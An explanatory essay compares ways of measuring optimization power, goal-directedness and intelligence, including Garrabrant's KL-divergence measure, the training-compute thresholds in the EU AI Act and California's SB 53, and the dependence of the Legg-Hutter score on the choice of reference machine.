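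Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, proposed giving up the sixth requirement. His measure asks for the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would have produced a result at least this good. It measures disturbance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes drawn from p with a code designed for another distribution p′:

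OP = the minimum of Σ p(x) · log₂(p(x) / p′(x)), over all p′ with at least as much expected utility as q.

A system that changes the world drastically for a small benefit gets credit only for the small change that would have been enough to produce it. If expected utility falls, the system gets a negative score, based on the smallest change that would make up the loss.

With one good and one bad outcome, the nearest distribution that is good enough is q itself. If a system raises the chance of the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.9, its score is

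0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.74 bits.

Raising the chance from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as only about 0.06 bits. Rescaling utility has no effect, because the formula uses utility only to decide which distributions are good enough. Splitting the bad outcome into several equally bad ones has no effect either, whereas measures that count options, such as empowerment, can change when someone describes the world in more detail.

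The scores for successive steps do not add up to the score for the whole change. Raising the chance of the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.8 scores 0.32 bits. If the system then raises it to 0.9, with 0.8 as the new baseline, its total is 0.39 bits, whereas a system that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 in one step scores 0.74 bits. Making the good outcome certain scores infinitely many bits, even if its chance was already 0.99.

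The sequel acknowledges that other notions of disturbance are possible. One alternative is to swap p and p′ in the formula. The table compares a system that raises the chance of success from 50% to 90% with one that raises it from 1% to 35% on another task.

| Measure | From 50% to 90% | From 1% to 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in expected utility, in units of best minus worst | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Gain in expected utility, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 3.4 |
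| Garrabrant's measure | 0.74 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Garrabrant's measure with p and p′ swapped | 0.53 bits | 1.40 bits |

The first and third measures favour the first system, and the other two favour the second. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of formula, even though everyone agrees on the goals, the baselines and the results. Garrabrant's proposal improves on the link to description length by removing the arbitrary scale of utility, but there are other reasonable ways to remove it.

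### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Another group of measures is based on how well a goal explains what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time.

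To score the mouse, they assume that it wants cheese and consider model mice ranging from completely random to perfectly consistent. Each model is as random as possible for the amount of cheese it gets. They choose the model that best predicts the real mouse and compare its predictions with those of a coin toss. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the improvement is 0.19 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. A mouse that always flees from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the measure treats consistent avoidance of the goal the same as consistent pursuit.

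This method doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of utility. If someone doubles the value of cheese, the best-fitting model becomes half as sensitive to value, and its predictions stay the same. But the method has its own baseline, a mouse that chooses each available action with equal probability. If someone lists four possible moves instead of two, and only one leads to the cheese, a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 2 bits instead of 1.

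If the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search for the utility function that gives the highest score. Hanson's objection then applies in full, because any system that behaves predictably is perfectly directed towards performing its own actions. They avoid this by restricting the goal to a chosen set of variables that excludes the actions. They acknowledge that the result is "highly dependent" on this choice, and that a low score may only mean nobody thought to measure the right variable.

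Their experiments show how the search can find a goal other than the one a system has. They placed an agent in a small grid with a cliff and a rewarded region, then enlarged the region from one square to four along each of two edges. As the task became easier, the agent's score for the true goal fell, since success was weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so its behavior fit the goal of reaching only those squares.

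An earlier measure by Laurent Orseau, Legg and a colleague handles unknown goals differently. MacDermott and colleagues say it uses a universal prior over utility functions to judge whether a system is an agent or merely a device. Ten years after his exchange with Yudkowsky, Legg was thus weighting goals by program length, much as he and Hutter had weighted environments.

#### Is goal-directedness a property of the system?

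Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that there is no objective quantity to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. All three goals may predict the same path. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when a system can affect its goal only through an intermediate step, it looks at least as directed towards that step as towards the goal.

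Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to identify a system's goals from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly and can reach the same goal in many ways. This seems a lot to conclude from very small networks and raw weights, and the result is weak evidence about whether researchers could find goals in the internal activity of a large model. The argument about cheese is stronger, because better instruments would not remove the ambiguity if several goals fit everything the mouse would ever do.

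David Abel and colleagues go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a reference frame, a set of commitments that someone has to choose. One commitment is where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. For a company that uses an AI model, the boundary could go around the model, the model with its tools, or the whole company. The paper identifies four properties of agency and argues that each depends on an arbitrary choice of this kind.

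*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system. It proposes looking at how a system processes information, and reserves agency for the highest of three classes of processing.

The objection does not quite succeed, because a quantity can depend on a frame and still be objective. A train's speed is one number relative to the platform and another relative to a passing car, and both are facts about the train. But physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames. Abel and colleagues leave a precise mathematical construction of their frames to future research, so two people who draw the boundary in different places cannot yet convert one result into the other.

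### The initial distribution in recent work

Formal work in 2026 still defines optimizers relative to a starting point. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a powerful agent optimizes for something slightly different from human values. They define an optimizer as a rule that takes a power k, a target value function g and an initial distribution p, and returns a new distribution. When k = 0, the distribution doesn't change. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to outcomes whose value under g is arbitrarily close to the maximum.

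The paper's main example multiplies the initial probability of each outcome x by e^(k·g(x)), where k is the optimization power and g(x) is the outcome's value, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If two outcomes start out equally likely and have values of 0 and 1, a power of 1 raises the chance of the better one to 73%, and a power of 2 raises it to 88%. Doubling the values has the same effect as doubling k, so k is meaningful only once the scale of g is fixed. Even then, k can't be compared between different optimizers, because the definition also allows an optimizer that moves straight to the best outcome for any power above zero.

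This does not undermine their results, which concern unlimited power. They call a target catastrophic only if it ruins human values in the limit for every initial distribution and every optimizer, so they don't have to choose one of either. Tarsney's ordering is incomplete, but absolute power is likewise an exception. The initial distribution doesn't matter when power is unlimited, as long as it gives every outcome some chance. When power is limited, as it is for all existing systems, the initial distribution and the scale both affect how far a given k moves the world.

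## Training compute as a measure that names no tasks

Measuring optimization power in bits requires a goal and a baseline, and averaging over tasks requires weights. Regulators have mostly avoided these choices by using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. Training compute can be counted without specifying a task, goal or baseline, and a company can estimate it before training starts. But it does not measure what the trained system can do.

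### Counting operations

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Training a model uses a huge number of these operations to gradually adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an A100, an AI chip from 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week.

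The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate the total. The first uses the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U,

where N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's top speed and U the share of that speed actually achieved. One model in the guidelines took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If they achieved half of that, the total is about 6.6 × 10²³. Ten thousand such chips would reach 10²⁵ in a little over three weeks.

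The second uses the model's design:

C ≈ 6 · P · D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and working out the corrections takes about twice as many operations. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7.5 × 10²². The model in the first example has only one billion parameters, yet it took almost nine times as much compute.

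These estimates are good enough for most purposes. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, report that the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. Estimates from the hardware and design methods can differ by up to a factor of two when some inputs are guesses.

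Measuring training compute still requires deciding which operations count. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, and learning from the move took about 10¹¹, so counting the search makes the total roughly 500 times larger. Erben and colleagues would count it, because the games had little value except for training that network.

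They also discuss BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. They suggest that the factor of 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16, because those operations use about 38 times less energy. This adjustment weights operations by energy, whereas the European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision.

### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, but the European Commission's guidelines say it is "not feasible" to list the tasks such a model must be able to perform. Instead, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

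A higher threshold, 10²⁵, triggers the stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶, the same number used earlier in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Duties above the line | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments |
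| Can a developer contest its model's classification? | Yes | No |
| Can a regulator add a model below the line? | Yes | No |
| Who can change the number? | The Commission | The state legislature |

The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the EU rule with amendments up to July 2026, still gives the training-compute threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

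According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The developer can argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk, but under the guidelines it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission treats a model with safeguards as one that still poses the risk, so promising safeguards is not enough. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

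The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. The criteria for doing so, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, start with the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. The Commission also mentions capability evaluations, the number of users, and access to tools.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains no procedure for contesting the classification or for adding smaller models. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can apply a definition before training and whether outsiders can verify the result, and both considerations favour compute over tests of capability.

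The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* noted that New York was still considering its own law, the RAISE Act, when California's passed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

### How the meaning of the number drifts

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If training becomes g times more efficient each year, a result that once took 10²⁵ operations will take

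10²⁵ / gᵗ

after t years. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of about 3 and about 6 for g.

| Years later | Compute needed if g = 3 | Compute needed if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

After three years at the faster rate, training a model as capable as one that used to sit on the systemic-risk line would take fewer than 10²³ operations, below even the line for general-purpose models. At the slower rate, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations would be as capable as one that used to take 2.7 × 10²⁶, well above California's line.

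The rate depends on the choice of tasks, because efficiency here means the compute needed to reach a given level of performance on a task. The figure of 3 comes from the decline in the compute needed to match a 2012 image recognition result, and studies of language models found similar or higher rates. The figure of 6 comes from performance across a range of benchmarks.

The drift may not be smooth either. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains to many small improvements, but Erben and colleagues expect breakthroughs to come suddenly. They add that experiments to measure efficiency in the largest models are too expensive to run.

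A regulator who wants the line to mark a fixed level of ability should therefore keep lowering it. But the compute used for the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so tracking the most advanced models means raising it. Starting from 10²⁵, three years of fourfold growth would put the line at 6.4 × 10²⁶, about 1,700 times the 3.7 × 10²³ needed to mark the same level of ability.

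The EU has not settled on either aim. The Commission says "high-impact capabilities" do not refer to a fixed level, which suggests raising the threshold as the best models improve. In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ because they thought 10²⁵ would include too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ ranged from 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

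Raising the compute threshold leaves more capable models below it. California's legislators recognized this when they wrote that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state might then need further legislation.

### Capability that training compute misses

Training compute is also a poor guide to how much computation a model uses to answer a question. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. Letting it reason for 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000 raises the computation per answer from about 2 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. The extra reasoning may solve a problem that the model would otherwise fail, but the training compute counted by the law stays the same. This kind of reasoning is also becoming cheaper. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score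 on reasoning, mathematics and science benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

Some training methods add a lot of ability for little compute. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions, reason or prefer better answers. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended leaving this later training out of the compute count, partly because it usually added only about 1% to the total. A year later, Erben and colleagues reported that DeepSeek had spent about 20% of its R1 model's compute on it. Both the EU and California include this later training in their counts.

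Counting the compute used after the main training run barely changes the total when the amount is tiny, even if the model improves. Erben and colleagues describe a version of Llama 3.1 405B that the Allen Institute for AI trained to prefer better answers. This step took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the original training compute, and raised the model's average score from 58.2 to 61.2. That gain is small, but they warn that such methods can greatly improve particular abilities that matter for risk. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the lower figure, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵.

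In distillation, a smaller "student" model is trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Under the EU guidelines, the student's total includes the compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer discards, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters generates 2 trillion tokens, and a student with 30 billion parameters is trained on them. Generating the data takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations and training the student takes 3.6 × 10²³, for a total of about 2 × 10²⁴. The student is well below the threshold even if the teacher was far above it. If the data are public, the compute used to generate them doesn't count either, so the student's total is only 3.6 × 10²³. California's law has no specific rule for distillation.

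Developers can also build a new model from the parameters of existing ones. If they combine ten models that each took 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the new model's compute under the guidelines is the sum of all ten, or 5 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, 5 × 10²⁴, because they doubt that such combinations usually create new abilities. The new model would then fall below the EU threshold unless further training raised its total above it.

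Giving a model tools doesn't increase its training compute. A model that can run programs and search the web can check its calculations and look up facts it never learned, so the same model can be much more useful in one product than in another. The Commission can consider tools when it designates a model, but the 10²⁵ presumption doesn't account for them.

### A filter for deciding whom to test

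Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these limits. Heim and Koessler call compute an "imperfect proxy for risk" and propose using it only as an initial filter. Under their proposal, a company whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. A harmless model above the threshold would undergo some unnecessary testing but would not face permanent restrictions.

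The case for compute as a filter is mostly practical. Regulators need to know which companies to watch before there is a model to test. Companies plan large training runs in advance, and the firms that rent out the chips could help verify the totals. Compute also roughly tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. Erben and colleagues argue that no other available measure does as well before deployment, and they would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Distillation undermines this use less, because a student model usually needs a strong teacher, whose developer may already have had to notify the regulator.

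The computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned in 2024 whether compute is a good proxy for risk, and warned that the thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misrepresented how the laws use the thresholds, which serve as a filter and so don't have to measure risk precisely. They were right about the EU Act, which allows developers to contest the presumption and the Commission to add models. Their reply is weaker for California's later law, which allows neither, although that law mostly imposes transparency duties.

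Hooker's concern about obsolescence has held up better. The 2025 study by Erben and colleagues, which Heim himself co-authored, found that the link between compute and capability had weakened. They warned that compute thresholds would become useless if companies kept the same base models and improved them through cheap later training. They saw no sign of this yet, because companies were still spending more on compute every year. But rising spending at the frontier doesn't show that models below the threshold are safe.

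A filter can also fail because it tracks the wrong kind of ability. More compute reliably improves a model's average next-token prediction over a large body of text. Erben and colleagues report that compute is more weakly linked to average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on individual ones. Compute is thus a proxy for an average, weighted by the choice of text or tests. A regulator worried about help with biological weapons needs to know how well a model does on one narrow group of tasks, which may have almost no weight in that average.

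The Commission's power to add models below the threshold is meant to catch smaller models that are unusually capable. Training compute does not show which models these are, so to use the power well the Commission needs test results for models that were exempt from testing, or reports from outsiders who have tried them. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to test first, but a weak reason to leave the rest untested.

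### Why the line is where it is

A count of training compute doesn't refer to any tasks, but justifying a particular number requires a view about which models the law should cover. The European Commission started from such a view when it chose the EU's 10²³ threshold. The AI Act says that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general, so the Commission looked at the compute used to train models of about that size. It changed the number after a public consultation, explaining that some of its earlier examples were academic models "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope".

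Even the guidelines' final examples fit the compute threshold poorly. A model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below it at 7.5 × 10²², while another with only 600 million parameters exceeds it at 1.3 × 10²³. The guidelines handle such cases by asking whether the model can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

Erben and colleagues think lawmakers probably chose 10²⁵ to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Checking whether a threshold predicts capability requires measuring capability in some other way. A developer who contests the presumption likewise has to submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and someone has to judge which benchmarks matter.

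One of the studies in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a method for this. The method applies principal components analysis to models' scores on a diverse set of benchmarks. This statistical technique finds the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. The weights come from the data, but someone must first select the benchmarks. If the set contained ten mathematics tests and one biology test, the main combination would probably reflect mathematics more than biology.

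A regulator could avoid naming tasks by setting its threshold at one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, an option that Erben and colleagues consider. This would reliably identify the developers that use the most compute, provided that they report their totals honestly. But if the largest run grew tenfold, the threshold would too, and a model trained with ten times the old threshold would only just meet the new one, with no change in what it could do.

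## Can one reference machine be singled out as natural?

Unlike training compute, the Legg-Hutter score measures ability, and it would count as prior-free if something other than taste determined its weights. These weights come from program lengths on a reference machine, so defending the score requires a reason to prefer one machine over the others. Sterkenburg describes choosing a universal machine as equivalent to choosing a computable weight function. A natural machine would therefore give natural weights, but finding one is no easier than justifying the weights directly.

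### A machine with a favourite string

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, begins with a machine that almost anyone would call unnatural. Let s be the result of a million tosses of a fair coin. An ordinary universal machine, which he calls U_nice, almost certainly has no short program for s, so feeding it random bits produces s with a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. Müller then defines a second machine, U_bad:

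- The program 0 outputs s.
- A program that consists of 1 followed by y does whatever U_nice does with y.
- No other program produces any output.

U_bad is universal, since it can run every program for U_nice with one extra bit. But half of all random inputs start with 0, so s now has a probability of at least one half. Müller thinks 2^−1,000,000 is clearly the better answer, but the usual definition of a universal machine gives no reason to prefer it. The design of U_bad resembles Hibbard's, with a string in place of an environment.

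He looks for the reason in how easily the machines emulate each other. U_bad needs one extra bit to emulate U_nice, but U_nice needs about a million to emulate U_bad, because the emulating program has to contain s. Perhaps unnatural machines are in general the ones that are hard to emulate.

To turn this into a measure, Müller defines a random walk through all universal machines. Feeding a machine one bit leaves it waiting for the rest of its input, and in that state it behaves like some other machine. (After reading a 1, U_bad behaves exactly like U_nice.) At each step, the walk tosses a coin for the next bit and moves to the resulting machine. If one of the two bits would lead to a machine that is no longer universal, the walk takes the other. Müller hoped that it would visit natural machines often and unnatural ones rarely. The long-run share of visits to each machine U would then be its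 weight μ(U), and the average

P(s) = Σ μ(U) · P_U(s), summed over all universal machines U,

would give the probability of s without favouring any particular machine.

In a simplified case with only two machines, suppose that s has ten bits and that the walk moves from the nice machine to the bad one with probability 1/1,024 and back with probability 1/2. In the long run it makes equally many moves in each direction, so it spends only 1/513 of its time at the bad machine.

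### Why the walk never settles

With infinitely many machines, the walk can drift away and never return. Müller proves this with a machine M₁ that reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If a block contains only zeros, M₁ passes the rest of the input to an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it goes on to the next block. M₂ is the machine M₁ becomes after getting past the first block, M₃ is the one it becomes after the second, and so on. All of them are universal, because a block of zeros always starts the ordinary machine.

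A random block of i bits consists only of zeros with probability 2^−i, so the walk moves from Mᵢ to Mᵢ₊₁ with probability 1 − 2^−i. The chance that it continues along this sequence forever is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289.

A walk that starts at M₁ thus has at least a 29% chance of never returning there. Because every universal machine can reach every other, a standard result about random walks implies that the probability that the walk is at any given machine shrinks to zero. No weights μ(U) exist, so the average is undefined. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because each machine in the sequence mostly emulates a slightly modified copy of itself.

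His second proof uses renaming instead of such an odd sequence. Any computable rule that renames strings one for one, such as swapping all 0s and 1s, can be applied to the output of every machine. The renamed machines emulate each other through the same inputs as the originals. The walk therefore has to give a machine and its renamed version equal weight, and a string and its new name equal weight. But different renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many equal probabilities can sum to at most 1 only if they are all zero. Equal weights over infinitely many environments fail for the same reason.

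### How far the renaming argument reaches

Müller goes further and concludes that every other attempt to eliminate the dependence on a machine must fail too. In his example, someone who wants to define the complexity of a box of gas at one moment has to write its state as a string. They might list the particles' positions before their velocities or after them, and they might use any of several data formats. Switching schemes renames the states, which can change their complexities. Anyone who writes down environments for the Legg-Hutter score faces the same choice.

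The argument rules out any criterion that depends only on which machines emulate which others, and through which inputs. Every universal machine has renamed versions with exactly the same pattern of emulation, so no such criterion can single one out. For other criteria, Müller argues for his conclusion but does not prove it. A criterion could also depend on the size of a machine's list of rules or on the machine's energy use. Renaming can change both, because the machine may have to do the renaming in addition to its original work.

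The argument also doesn't show that the remaining ambiguity is large. A renaming that a short program can carry out changes complexities only by about the length of that program. Swapping 0s and 1s takes a few bits, whereas exchanging s with a very simple string takes about a million. (These lengths also depend on a machine, but on any ordinary one the first is far shorter than the second.) Renaming is therefore no reason to treat U_bad and U_nice as equally natural. But a few bits can be enough to change a ranking. In the earlier example of agents A and B, a one-bit difference in the complexity of one environment produced an exact tie. So Müller's argument makes a completely machine-independent score very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a class of similar machines that all give the same results for large differences between agents.

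One could instead require that renaming make no difference to the score. Requiring this for every possible pattern of button swaps leads to the indifference prior, under which all agents tie. A weaker symmetry need not make all agents tie. Leike and Hutter mention a proposal to choose a "symmetric" universal prior, under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. For example, each environment could have the same weight as a copy in which every reward r becomes 1 − r. A random agent that earns 0.7 in one then earns 0.3 in the other. This fixes the midpoint of the scale, but many priors have the same symmetry.

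### Smaller sets of machines

Müller's walk does settle down on some restricted sets of machines, even infinite ones. To build such a set, he chooses a universal machine U and a short reset word, such as 01. Each machine in the set can behave in any way until the reset word appears in its input, and then it acts like U on whatever follows the last reset word. The reset word keeps recurring in random input, so the walk keeps returning to the same machine.

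Müller shows that the resulting weights remove some of the quirks of individual machines. If the set also contains, for each machine, a version with 0s and 1s swapped in the output, then the strings 10111 and 01000 have the same probability. The weights also partly reflect how easily machines can emulate each other. If one machine can emulate another with k extra bits, the emulated machine gets at least 2^−k times the weight of the one emulating it. For a set that contains both U_nice and U_bad, this guarantees only that U_nice gets at least half the weight of U_bad, which is far less than Müller had hoped.

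Instead of choosing a single machine, one now has to choose a set of machines. With a two-bit reset word, a slightly modified version of U gets at least a quarter of the total weight, whatever other machines the set contains. Renaming the outputs of all the machines in a set produces another set that works equally well, so no set can be uniquely natural.

#### Counting states and symbols

Legg and Hutter's suggestion to limit a machine's internal states and tape symbols uses information that Müller's walk ignores, and it easily excludes U_bad. In a standard machine with n states and two symbols, the list of rules has 2n entries. Each entry specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state comes next, so it has 4n possible values. A machine needs about 30,000 states to store a million random bits in this list.

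A rule that picks the machine with the fewest states and symbols still requires several decisions. A machine can often manage with fewer states if it has more symbols, so the rule must specify how many symbols a state is worth. It must also specify how many tapes the machine has and how to read its output. Even then, two machines can tie. Swapping the 0s and 1s that a machine prints can leave its size unchanged, but a machine that favoured sequences of 0s would then favour sequences of 1s. Averaging over all the smallest machines would remove this tie, but the earlier decisions would remain. A machine with few rules may also need unnecessarily long programs, so the smallest universal machine may not even be additively optimal.

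Leike and Hutter pointed out that the other criterion, short interpreters in both directions, requires choosing an ordinary machine for comparison. With his walk, Müller in effect tried to use all machines as the comparison at once.

### Agreeing on a machine

If no machine is natural, people could agree on one. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, which Hutter co-wrote, proposes a "Schelling point" machine, one that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. The machine would be minimal and preferably easy to build given the laws of physics. Everything else an observer knows goes into a store of background information that programs can read. Someone who prefers Python can put a Python interpreter in the store, and a Python program then needs only a short pointer to it. Hutter and his co-authors call the machine and the store together an "information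 vantage point".

Rathmanner and Hutter had already suggested something similar for prediction. The choice of machine can matter a great deal for a short sequence, because for any short sequence and any continuation, some machine predicts that continuation. Putting all of scientific knowledge in front of the sequence makes the whole so long that the choice hardly matters.

The new paper adds a guarantee that a rival method can predict a sequence much better than this one only if the rival's code contains information about the sequence that is missing from the store. No small program can reliably create such information, even with random numbers. A bad choice of shared machine therefore makes an observer's predictions only a little worse, provided that the store contains a better machine.

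Simplicity now depends on what is in the store. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can fetch it with a command of about 30 characters. A store would likewise shorten the descriptions of some environments in the Legg-Hutter score. Suppose the rules of chess take 1,000 bits on the bare machine, and a store containing a chess program reduces this to a 30-bit pointer. This raises the weight of chess by a factor of 2^970, and raises Deep Blue's score too. A store that contained the whole internet, or a trained language model, would favour whatever people have written about most. Observers have different stores for good reasons, but a shared score requires a single store, and someone has to choose its contents.

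If people already share several machines, they face the smaller choice of how to order them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* shows how to list the machines in the store so that none loses more than a fixed number of bits, but they cannot all have the shortest pointer. In the paper's code for numbers, the pointer to the first machine takes one bit and the pointer to the second takes three, so programs for the first start with four times the weight.

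The guarantee also doesn't cover decisions. It applies to predictors that state a probability for each bit and are penalized according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the bit that occurred. Such predictors can hedge. If a predictor must choose 0 or 1, Putnam's argument shows how to construct a sequence on which it gets every bit wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" gets at least half of them right. An agent that must press one of two buttons faces the same problem. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that the choice of machine is harmless when scoring agents.

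### Weighting all the machines

One could also refuse to choose and spread some weight over every universal machine. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies this idea for prediction. A *hyperprior* H gives each universal machine Uᵢ a weight, and the combined probability of a string x is

P_H(x) = Σ H(Uᵢ) · P_Uᵢ(x), summed over all i.

This is Müller's average, except that someone chooses the weights (the hyperprior) instead of deriving them from a random walk. Young proves that these mixtures form exactly the same class as the priors from single universal machines, so averaging leads to no new priors and doesn't lead to a neutral one. Young acknowledges that the method depends on the hyperprior just as the original depends on the machine.

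Of the two earlier agents, A scores 0.025 higher on the first machine, and B scores about 0.084 higher on the second. If we average the weights from the two machines, we still have to choose how much of the hyperprior each machine gets, and that choice determines which agent scores higher. A scores higher only if the first machine gets more than about 77%, so B scores higher with an equal split.

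The hierarchy is more useful when there are data to learn from. After each observed sequence, the hyperprior shifts towards machines that gave the sequence a high probability, so its initial weights matter less as data accumulate. Young shows that the hierarchy's total excess error relative to the machine that generated the data is less than −log₂ of that machine's initial weight. If the weight was 1/1,024, the total is less than 10 bits, or under 0.01 bits per sequence on average over 1,000 sequences.

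If someone used this method to set the weights in the score, a large sample of environments could mostly replace the arbitrary starting point, but the weights would then depend on where the sample came from. The same is true of Genewein and colleagues' suggestion to train a predictor on data from interesting sources. This may well be a sensible way to choose weights, but its justification would be facts about which tasks occur rather than the mathematics of computation.

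Young's theorem implies that a narrower class of priors with better properties can only come from restricting the weights over machines, because arbitrary weights always give back the full class. Young calls this a partial answer to the problem of identifying natural machines, which Hutter listed as open in 2009.

### Claims that hold for every machine

Müller now takes a different approach from his random walk. In *Realism about the external world*, written with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, he uses universal priors in a theory of what observers should expect to experience. He counts a claim as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine. He also requires predictions to be the same for every suitable way of encoding an observer's state as a string, and compares this to how predictions in general relativity do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

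Requiring agreement between all machines works well for some purposes, because universal priors resemble each other more closely than ordinary probability distributions do. For any two universal machines, the probabilities they give to the same string differ by at most a fixed factor, however long the string is. Between ordinary distributions, the factor can grow with the length of the string. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time is 1.02 times as likely as a fair coin to produce a single head, but about 400 million times as likely to produce 1,000 heads in a row. Numerical probabilities under universal priors are still uncertain by the fixed factor, so the claims on which all machines agree mostly concern long strings.

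*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes how short-run predictions depend on the choice of machine. On a "natural" machine, a string of zeros is simpler than one that begins with zeros and continues with ones. On a "gruesome" machine, the second string is simpler. Without a principled reason to prefer the natural machine, someone who has seen only zeros has no reason to expect another zero. Defenders of Solomonoff prediction reply that all universal priors converge as more data arrive.

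That reply can work for a predictor, but not for the Legg-Hutter score, because the score's weights are fixed in advance and are never updated on data.

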